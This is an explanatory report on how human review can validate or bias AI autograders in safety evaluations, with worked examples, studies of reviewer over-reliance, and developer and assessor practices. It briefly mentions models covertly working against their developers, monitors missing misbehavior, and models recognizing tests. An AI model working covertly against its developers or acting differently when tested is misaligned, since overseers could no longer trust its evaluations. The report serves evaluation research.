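Jung and colleagues let an autograder grade only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold. Their method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on those cases. If the autograder isn't confident enough, a stronger model tries. If no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict, and an evaluator could send the case to a person.

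The evaluator needs a few hundred human labels to set the threshold. The method starts with a very high threshold and calculates an upper limit on how often the autograder disagrees with people on cases above it. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate. If the evaluator accepts a 10% risk that the guarantee fails, guaranteeing 95% agreement takes at least 45 labelled cases with no disagreements, and guaranteeing 99% takes at least 230.

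The confidence measure is also new. The autograder is given a few examples of one annotator's choices and predicts that person's verdict, then repeats this for four other annotators. Its confidence is high if the five predictions agree. This method raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC on AlpacaEval to 0.72 and roughly halved the gap between its confidence and its agreement with people.

On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 78% of cases. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and used 500 human labels. Their chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials while grading 63% of the cases. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate met it in 0.1% of trials. People disagreed with each other more on the cases the chain did not grade, so an evaluator who sends such cases to reviewers should plan for more than one reviewer per case.

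The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the threshold on answers from some models and applying it to answers from others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials. Both sets came from the same site and involved the same question, so the test gives little evidence of whether the guarantee would hold for a new attack or a new style of refusal.

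High agreement between the autograder and people doesn't ensure an accurate harmful rate. Suppose the autograder is confident about exactly the 1,700 responses it didn't flag, and people review the other 300. It agrees with people on 98.8% of the responses it keeps, which easily meets a 95% guarantee. But those responses include all 20 harmful ones it missed, so the reported rate is 9%, the same as with flagged-only review. Leaving the unconfident cases out of the score would be worse, because the autograder labels every response it keeps as safe and the reported rate would be zero. Dorner and colleagues warn of this kind of bias whenever abstentions are related to how well the evaluated model did. To estimate the harmful rate, evaluators also need people to review a random sample of the confident cases.

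## Giving reviewers AI help without biasing them

Evaluators have to decide what reviewers see as well as which responses they review. One option is to have the autograder grade some responses and people grade the rest without seeing its output, which keeps the human verdicts independent. Another is to show reviewers AI output on the case they are grading, such as a suggested verdict, a list of possible problems or a relevant quotation. This can make reviewers more accurate, but it can also cause over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines mainly as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

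*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that frequent agreement with the AI doesn't prove over-reliance, because people might have reached the same verdict alone. Researchers detect over-reliance by comparing people with and without AI help on the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Dividing fact-checks by the AI's confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested both kinds of help. The task was to judge whether one sentence from a response by Google's chatbot was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers had labelled each one.

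The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. 475 crowdworkers also rated the sentences without help, with about five or six people rating each sentence.

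The researchers then divided the sentences. If the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers' majority vote decided. Otherwise the AI's verdict stood.

| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Divided by the AI's confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% |

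The division helped because people, though less accurate than the AI overall, were more accurate where it was unsure. The gain over the AI alone is about 30 sentences, which may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences. With new ratings from more practised crowdworkers, the division reached 90.3%, again on the same sentences.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

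In the next wave, Jain and colleagues divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows the average accuracy of individual reviewers on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What reviewers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
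|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Showing reviewers selected quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made reviewers much worse when it was wrong. Showing search results without selected quotations made little difference. Showing two opposing arguments also made little difference, perhaps because this display had twice as much text as any other.

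A likely explanation is that a verdict with a fluent argument lets reviewers skip the checking. Reviewers who see only quotations still have to work out whether the sources support the sentence. Software also checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but nothing comparable checked the argument, so the quotations can be useful even when the verdict is wrong.

Every version of the assistant included a warning that it could be misleading, but this did not prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues also offered some reviewers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, and those who saw the verdict still relied on it too much.

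Whether showing a reviewer the AI's verdict helps depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for easier sentences, quotations alone would be the better display until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than a single reviewer with either display. Showing a reviewer the verdict would therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between about 74% and 76%.

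The study's highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from dividing the sentences and giving people the quotations. This is two points above the division with unassisted people, but the reviewers given quotations had more practice, because their round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later comparison of practised reviewers, the divided system scored 90.3% without help, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the full output, including the AI's confidence. Practice therefore probably explains much of the two-point gain.

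Fact-checking also differs from harm grading. A search can find outside evidence about whether a sentence is true, but whether a fraud message is ready to send depends on the message and the rubric. The closest equivalent to a quotation is a passage from the response shown next to the rule that might apply, and highlighting that passage already hints at a verdict. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict is promising for safety evaluations, but evaluators need to test it on harmful responses.

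### Labels that move towards the suggestion

The danger is greater when people's labels will later be used as the reference for judging the same AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, using 20 themes. Some people had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

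The suggestions did not save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Suggestions can save time on other tasks. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), they cut the time experts took to extract information from text by 25%. Suggestions can save typing in that kind of task, but a reviewer who is given a suggested judgement still has to check it.

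People who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their labels but did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task. Confidence can rise simply because an AI agrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists whose confidence rose or fell while their diagnosis stayed the same mostly gave trust in the AI as the reason.

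When crowdworkers couldn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, a majority chose only 40% of them. With the suggestions on screen, a majority chose 81% to 87%, even when the form identified the suggestions as AI-generated. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same. The results of the analysis also changed, with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appearing in four excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

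Some of the new labels may have been better, since a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct answers to check this against. Even if the labels improved, they were no longer a fair test of GPT-4, because its output had influenced them.

An invented example with known answers shows how much this can matter. In the random sample of 200 from the batch, the autograder makes 12 false alarms and 2 misses. Suppose reviewers would label every response correctly on their own, but accept half of the autograder's errors when they see its verdicts first.

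| | Reviewers don't see the verdicts | Reviewers accept half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Responses labelled harmful | 20 | 25 |
| Apparent false alarms | 12 | 6 |
| Apparent misses | 2 | 1 |
| Agreement with the autograder | 93% | 96.5% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Apparent precision | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful rate after correction | 10% | 12.5% |

The autograder is identical in both columns. Under these assumptions,

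apparent error rate = true error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers accept)

This problem also affects the statistical corrections, because they can remove only the part of the autograder's bias that the human labels reveal. Here, 2.5 of the original five points of bias remain. The developer's ceiling was 12%, so the model would fail because reviewers had seen the verdicts.

Adding more reviewers won't reveal the bias if they all see the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five people chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked without help, and 38% when the form highlighted those themes. An evaluator would normally take this rise in agreement as a sign of better labels.

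### Reviewing with an AI critic

A critic is a model that lists possible problems in an answer instead of grading it. In the best-known early test, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

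The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. These teams wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, but did not find more bugs than CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't measure how much critiques helped reviewers find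 problems. Some contractors may also have accepted a problem that wasn't real.

Later work on critiques has given modest or uncertain gains. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asked people to critique a small model's answers to mathematics questions, and then to critique the critiques. The model was right on 46.1% of the questions. People were right on 53.1% when critiquing its answers and on 56.3% when critiquing the critiques. The model's percentage suggests a set of 128 questions, which is small enough that the seven-point gap between the model and the first critiques could easily be chance.

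A critique may also bias reviewers even if it doesn't state a verdict. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but a shared list of problems could plausibly narrow the range of opinions by directing everyone to the same points. A safety reviewer who reads a critique about dangerous chemicals might pay less attention to a privacy violation in the same response.

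### Whether human review can validate a poor autograder

Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that having people check an AI's proposals can become "expensive theater". Reviewers see a plausible verdict and approve it. The evaluator then treats the approvals as human labels and finds that the autograder agrees with them. Readers trust the result because people took part, but the agreement partly measures how willing the reviewers were to accept the AI's suggestions.

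Even a useless autograder can get a high kappa if reviewers accept its errors. Suppose an autograder flags 300 of the batch's 2,000 responses at random. It makes about 440 errors, and its kappa against independent labels is zero. If reviewers accept half of those errors, its kappa against their labels rises to 0.54. If they accept three quarters, it rises to 0.78, which is higher than the real autograder's 0.68 against independent labels.

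In some experiments, people often accept wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw what they believed were an AI's ratings of mammograms. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

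That detail also points to a weakness in the argument, because a random autograder would make absurd mistakes and reviewers would probably stop trusting it. The risk of bias is greatest when an autograder is usually right and its errors are plausible, such as flagging refusals that discuss the crime at length.

Some experts also resist wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable both with and without false AI findings. For inexperienced readers, the false findings reduced that number from 19 to 7. The study had only 30 readings per group, so it doesn't outweigh the mammogram result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the task as well as on experience.

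A high approval rate in real use is harder to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of those it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials were rubber-stamping its predictions, because the first covers all predictions and the second only the high-risk ones. If RisCanvi rated most prisoners low-risk and was usually right about them, officials could have had good reasons to agree with it often.

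Dietz's warning is therefore justified for labels people make after seeing the autograder's verdict. Hiding the verdict removes this cause of false agreement, but people and autograders can still make the same mistakes independently. In the DeepMind study, unassisted reviewers were also wrong on 38.5% of the low-confidence sentences the AI got wrong.

### Choosing what reviewers see

For reference labels, reviewers should record their verdict before they see any AI output. Agudo and colleagues tested whether this order matters in two experiments. In one, 150 people judged three criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last case. The wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before giving their own judgement. Some of the advantage of judging first is automatic, since advice can't affect a verdict that someone has already given, but reference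 labels should be independent of the advice.

It is less clear whether judging first improves the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that people might become attached to a wrong first estimate, and calls this an open question. The evaluator should therefore save the reviewer's verdicts from before and after seeing the autograder's, and use the first to measure the autograder's accuracy. Reviewers also shouldn't reconsider only the cases where they disagree with the autograder, because every change would then move the labels towards its verdicts. Another reviewer who hasn't seen the autograder's verdict or the first reviewer's can settle those disagreements.

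Hiding the autograder's verdict may not be enough if the way responses are selected reveals it. Reviewers who know their queue contains only flagged responses know the autograder called every one harmful. The evaluator can mix in unflagged responses, which the random audit needs anyway, and shuffle the order.

Dietz proposes that people write the criteria and AI only checks whether responses meet them. In her prototype, an expert highlights important text or writes a note, and a language model rewords it as a question and shows which responses match. The expert still decides what matters, but Dietz hasn't tested whether this gives more accurate scores. The expert can also adjust the weights after seeing how the systems rank, which could bias the scores toward what the expert already believed.

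If the aim is to find harm rather than to test the autograder, showing reviewers evidence without a label is a reasonable starting point. The DeepMind results support this for reviewers with little practice, and suggest leaving out the label for practised reviewers too. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists other designs that researchers have tested, including markings that the reader can switch off and a record of each time the reader overrules the AI. Such a record helps an evaluator find recurring errors, but it omits errors that reviewers accepted.

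Planted errors can measure how often reviewers accept the AI's wrong verdicts. The evaluator takes responses with well-established labels, attaches a wrong verdict to each and mixes them into the queue. If reviewers accept 10 of 20 wrong verdicts, the true rate could be from 27% to 73%. If they accept 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%, but this takes about five hours of review. The planted errors should resemble the autograder's real ones, because people may catch crude mistakes and still accept subtle ones. Each reviewer needs some of them, since people differ in how they use AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, attitudes towards AI predicted success at reviewing its suggestions better than demographic factors did.

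There is much less evidence on workload. Dietz blames time pressure for rubber-stamping and notes that experts tire, but doesn't test either effect. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues varied how many cases people had to review per hour. Jain and colleagues found that every form of assistance made reviewers slower, so a quota based on unassisted work would leave too little time to check the AI's evidence. An evaluator can spread planted errors evenly through a shift, see when reviewers start accepting more of them, and end later shifts before that point.

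## Testing and reporting whether human review helped

Human review can make a safety score less accurate. Suppose reviewers read the 300 flagged responses in the batch and clear all 120 false alarms, but also wrongly clear half of the 180 harmful responses. The reported harmful rate falls from 15% to 4.5%. The true rate is 10%, so the error grows from 5 percentage points to 5.5. The developer can still describe the result as human-reviewed. To find out whether the review helped, an evaluator needs labels that those reviewers had no part in making.

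### Which results count as an improvement

Closer agreement between the final grades and the reviewers' judgments is not evidence that the grades improved. In this example, the autograder's grades matched the reviewers' judgments on 30% of the flagged responses, and the corrected grades matched on 100%. The second figure would have been 100% whatever the reviewers decided, because their judgments became the final grades.

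The evaluator can instead measure bias, which is the average gap between the reported rate and the true rate. A narrower interval is also an improvement, but only if it still contains the true rate as often as it should. The autograder's 2,000 grades alone give a narrow interval, 13.4% to 16.6%, that does not contain the true rate. If the aim is to catch harm, the evaluator can count how many of the 20 misses the review finds.

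The evaluator has to decide which outcome matters before the review starts, because different outcomes can favor different designs. Reviewing only the flagged responses finds more harm than reviewing a random sample, but only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often harm occurs. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan lists defining the measure before testing as one of Anthropic's three priorities for developers, along with validating AI graders against people and reporting uncertainty.

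Someone choosing between two models mostly needs to know how they rank. If a second model had a true rate of 8%, random samples of 500 human labels per model would rank the two correctly about 90% of the time. Reviewing each model's flagged responses and a random 200 of the rest would rank them correctly about 99% of the time, if the autograder's errors were similar on both.

A test can rank models correctly even when the rates it measures are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases, but models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. Such a test is good enough for choosing between models, but not for enforcing a limit on the harmful rate.

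### An equal-cost test

A fair test gives each method the same budget and checks all the results against one reference set. For the batch, the budget could be 25 hours, enough for 500 reviews.

| Method | How it uses the 25 hours | Explanation the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Autograder only | It doesn't, so it serves as the baseline | The score had no error to correct |
| Random audit | People review 500 responses drawn by chance | Any 500 human labels would have helped as much |
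| Targeted review | People review all 300 flagged responses and a random 200 of the rest | |
| Better autograder | Staff rewrite the rubric and prompt and test other models as graders | The hours would have done more good if spent on the autograder |

The evaluator should use the weighted correction to combine the random audit with the autograder's grades. Otherwise the evaluator will credit targeted review with a gain that comes from combining human and autograder grades.

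The hours counted for building the better autograder have to include validating it. UK Government BEIS's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns developers that there is no reason to expect an AI judge to use the same criteria as their experts. Using a stronger model may not fix this. On TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals, Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Proposal quality is harder to define than harm, so the gap may be smaller in a safety evaluation.

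Building the reference set takes the most time. Two people label every response, and a third settles their disagreements. None of them should review responses for any of the methods being tested, or their mistakes would appear in both the reference labels and that method's results. If the first two disagree on 6% of the batch, as in the sample of 200, the labelling takes about 206 hours. A smaller random sample would take less time to label but would contain too few of the 20 misses to show which method finds more. An evaluator might reasonably run the full test once for each type of evaluation and repeat it when the rubric or autograder changes.

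The usual blinding applies to everyone who labels, and reviewers also shouldn't know which method they are working for.

Once the whole batch has reference labels, software can redraw the random samples a thousand times with almost no extra effort. Chen and colleagues did this with human votes on chatbot answers. The repeated draws show how often each method's interval contains the true rate and how often chance in the sampling would change the decision. But this procedure assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so real reviewers also need to work through at least one draw for each method.

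Planted cases test how often those reviewers make the error that matters most, which is missing a harmful response. Only one in 85 unflagged responses is harmful, and someone who has read 80 safe ones in a row may start to skim. If reviewers caught only half of the harmful responses in this group, the estimated rate would average 9.5% instead of 10%. To measure how many they catch, the evaluator can mix in harmful responses that the autograder is known to have missed, then leave them out of the score. Planting too many would overstate how much reviewers usually catch, because those who keep finding harm have a reason to stay alert.

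### The batch against a release limit of 12%

Suppose the developer decides in advance to release the model only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 12%. The true rate is 10%, so the developer should release the model. The last column gives the share of repeated draws in which each method would lead to release, using the usual formulas for the interval.

| Method | Typical result | Decision | Passes the model |
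|---|---|---|---|
| Autograder only | 15% | Fail | Never |
| Autograder with half as many errors of each kind | 12.5% | Fail | Never |
| Random 500, human labels alone | 7.7% to 12.3% | Undecided | About 40% of draws |
| Random 500, with the weighted correction | 8.4% to 11.6% | Pass | About 66% of draws |
| All 300 flagged and a random 200 of the rest | 8.8% to 11.2% | Pass | About 80% of draws |

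The model also typically passes with the random sample once the evaluator combines that sample with the autograder's grades. This correction accounts for about 26 points of the 40-point rise in the chance of a correct pass, and targeting accounts for the other 14. An evaluator who compared targeted review only with the uncorrected random sample would attribute the whole rise to targeting.

The targeted result is also less certain than it looks, because the estimate of missed harmful responses is based on only about two found among the 200 unflagged responses reviewed. If reviewers find exactly two, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval allows for up to 3.6% of unflagged responses being harmful. This puts the upper end for the whole batch at 12.0%, just over the limit, so an evaluator who had committed to the exact interval would have to call the result undecided. Reviewing another 200 unflagged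 responses would take 10 hours and typically lower the upper end to about 11.5%.

The usual formula looks better here partly because it shows no uncertainty when reviewers find no harmful responses among the 200. Its "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 92% of the time.

The evaluator also has to test whether each method would stop a model that should fail. Suppose the autograder missed 80 harmful responses instead of 20. The true rate would be 13%, but the autograder would still flag 300 responses. People who read only those would report 9% and pass the model every time. If they also read 200 of the others, chosen at random, they would find about nine more harmful responses, and they would wrongly pass the model in about 1% of such samples.

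A release process needs a separate outcome for undecided results. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release process for a marketing assistant. The process can promote a version, roll it back or hold it for engineers to examine, and it holds versions that narrowly miss a target, such as a 95% pass rate on safety tests. But it doesn't account for chance when it compares scores with targets, so it promotes a version that narrowly meets every target by luck. A safer rule is to hold the release whenever the uncertainty interval around a score includes the target, then collect more human reviews.

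### How few tests exist

Hardly any published work runs this comparison on a safety evaluation. Zrnic and Candès compared ways of choosing what people label, but they tested them on an opinion poll, census data and protein structures. The DeepMind team raised accuracy by sending people the fact-checks the AI was unsure about, but compared this with the AI alone and with people alone, not with a random audit of the same size. The correction in Coin Flip changed which attack looked most successful, but nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so we can't tell whether the new ranking is right.

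A simulation by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology comes closer. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers simulated human ratings based on five real datasets, including one on chatbot safety. They then created two artificial models, one worse than the other by a known amount, and tested thousands of ways to divide a fixed number of ratings among examples. When each example needed only a majority label, having a few people rate as many examples as possible worked best. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per example.

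An evaluator who can collect 500 reviews could have one person read each of 500 responses or ten people read each of 50. The simulation is useful for making that choice, but it provides no evidence for or against targeted review because it varied only how many people read each example, not which examples they read.

Studies of release processes can be circular too. Maiorano's process rolled back two versions of the assistant. According to the paper, an analysis that removed one measure at a time confirmed that both were severe regressions. Both versions would have passed without the measure of whether answers cited evidence. This shows which measure blocked them, but not whether blocking them was right, which takes a judgement from outside the process.

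Official guidance doesn't fill the gap either. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published advice on automated evaluations. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and using the same graders and rubric for every model. But it doesn't cover adversarial testing, evaluations of agents or evaluations of how a model tends to behave, which together make up most safety evaluations. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

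### What a report should disclose

The most specific advice on disclosure comes from ISED, Canada's innovation and industry department. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish the autograder's prompt and model version, the rubric given to human graders, and how extensively people audited the automated grades. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals, limitations and any conflicts of interest.

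That covers most of what a reader needs, but a statement about the "extent" of an audit could be too vague to check. "People reviewed 500 responses" describes a random audit and a targeted review equally well, although 182 harmful responses among those 500 would mean a harmful rate of 36% under one design and 10% under the other. A report on the batch could give these details:

| What to disclose | Example |
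|---|---|
| Rubric | A fraud message is harmful if a scammer could send it with little further work |
| Autograder | Model version, prompt and any changes during the evaluation |
| Selection of responses | All 300 flagged; 200 of the 1,700 unflagged, drawn by computer |
| Reviewers | Their expertise, training and number per response; whether they saw the autograder's grade |
| Agreement between reviewers | Alpha of 0.67 on 200 responses, with the rule for settling disputes |
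| What reviewers found | 180 harmful among the flagged, 2 among the unflagged, and the number skipped |
| Score before and after correction | 15% before; about 10% after, with the interval and the formula used |
| Release rule | The upper end must be below 12%, with the date the developer set this limit |

The counts matter most because they let a reader recalculate the rate, compute the exact interval and see that the result depends on two responses.

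Reports should also explain their confidence intervals. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. This is the range to expect with other questions of the same kind, assuming every answer was graded correctly. ISED treats grading errors separately and recommends human spot-checks to catch them. A reader who sees only the interval won't know that grading errors could be larger than the uncertainty it shows.

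Anthropic published a margin of ±0.29 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, which is about what chance alone would produce with 5,600 responses and a harmful rate of 1.2%. If the margin covers only chance, it leaves out grading errors, which could be larger. An autograder that wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would raise the measured harmful rate by more than three times the margin.

Developers have good safety reasons to withhold some details. ISED recommends against publishing hazardous questions and answers, working attack methods, and test sets that could end up in a later model's training data. Developers can still report how many responses people reviewed and what the reviewers found. If the rubric contains dangerous details, the developer can describe how experts wrote it and show it to trusted evaluators.

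### What developers publish

Anthropic recommends much of this to others. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's guidance for a $5 million grant program, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks applicants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports more of the November advice, including Anthropic's point that AI judges can prefer longer responses or favor models from their own company. Either bias could distort a comparison between two companies' models.

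Anthropic also recommends simulated conversations in which one inappropriate response at any point fails the model. This is a sensible way to test gradual manipulation, but it makes human checks more necessary, because false alarms add up over a conversation as they do over repeated attack attempts. It also makes each check slower, because people have to read the whole conversation to check a verdict. At three minutes a reply, 25 hours would cover 50 ten-reply conversations instead of 500 single responses.

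For the most dangerous capabilities, developers rely more on judgement than on a harmful rate. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise where teams used the model on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what number would have led to the opposite conclusion.

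It is fair to ask for a limit set in advance, because without one a developer can accept each modest rise as not quite enough to matter. Readers also need to know how closely the graders agreed, because a jump from 8.4 to 15 days means little if two graders typically differ by a week.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for misbehavior. It discloses weaknesses of each, including that monitors may miss misbehavior and that models may recognize a test. It does not describe people checking the graders' verdicts. OpenAI may well do this, but readers can't tell from the post how often, on which cases or with what results.

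### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can check what a developer doesn't publish, if they get access and can report what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In one review, according to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. A weak method can reach a correct conclusion, but readers then depend on METR's other reasons for thinking the risk is low.

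OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz quotes their terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
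| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training, by analyzing the inside of the models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

Transluce's assessment is the most relevant to human review, because the quality of an evaluation depends on its grades. The published terms don't specify that people will relabel a sample of responses, but six weeks would be enough time to do it. For a batch like this, two people could label the flagged responses and a random 200 of the rest in about 50 hours of work. A second assessment in early 2027 is meant to cover how evaluation results inform release decisions.

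The redaction terms are better than a simple veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. Readers would at least know that something is missing, though not how serious it is.

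Redactions already affect what assessors can report. METR analyzed how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating, in work separate from the new access program. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Review counts are less sensitive than that kind of data, so assessors could ask, before work begins, for the right to publish them.

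Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give assessors access like an employee's. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack, their engagements are short, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also call the terms a retreat. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that developers signed in September. The terms may meet the accord but still fall short of Altman's promise.

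Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A claim such as "the harmful rate is below 12%" would suit this approach well, because an assessor could draw a new sample and have different people label it. Apollo warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

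A ban on equity is not enough to make evaluators independent. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Anthropic has endorsed a proposal for companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund. This would reduce the financial pressure, but developers would still control access to their models.

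California has begun to regulate evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in 2026. One sets standards for the organizations that would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most advanced developers should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

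A definition of "audit" would make it harder to call a superficial check one. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. The minimum should therefore include checking a random sample of unflagged responses. Developers have an incentive to skip this check because it takes time and can only raise the reported rate of harmful responses.
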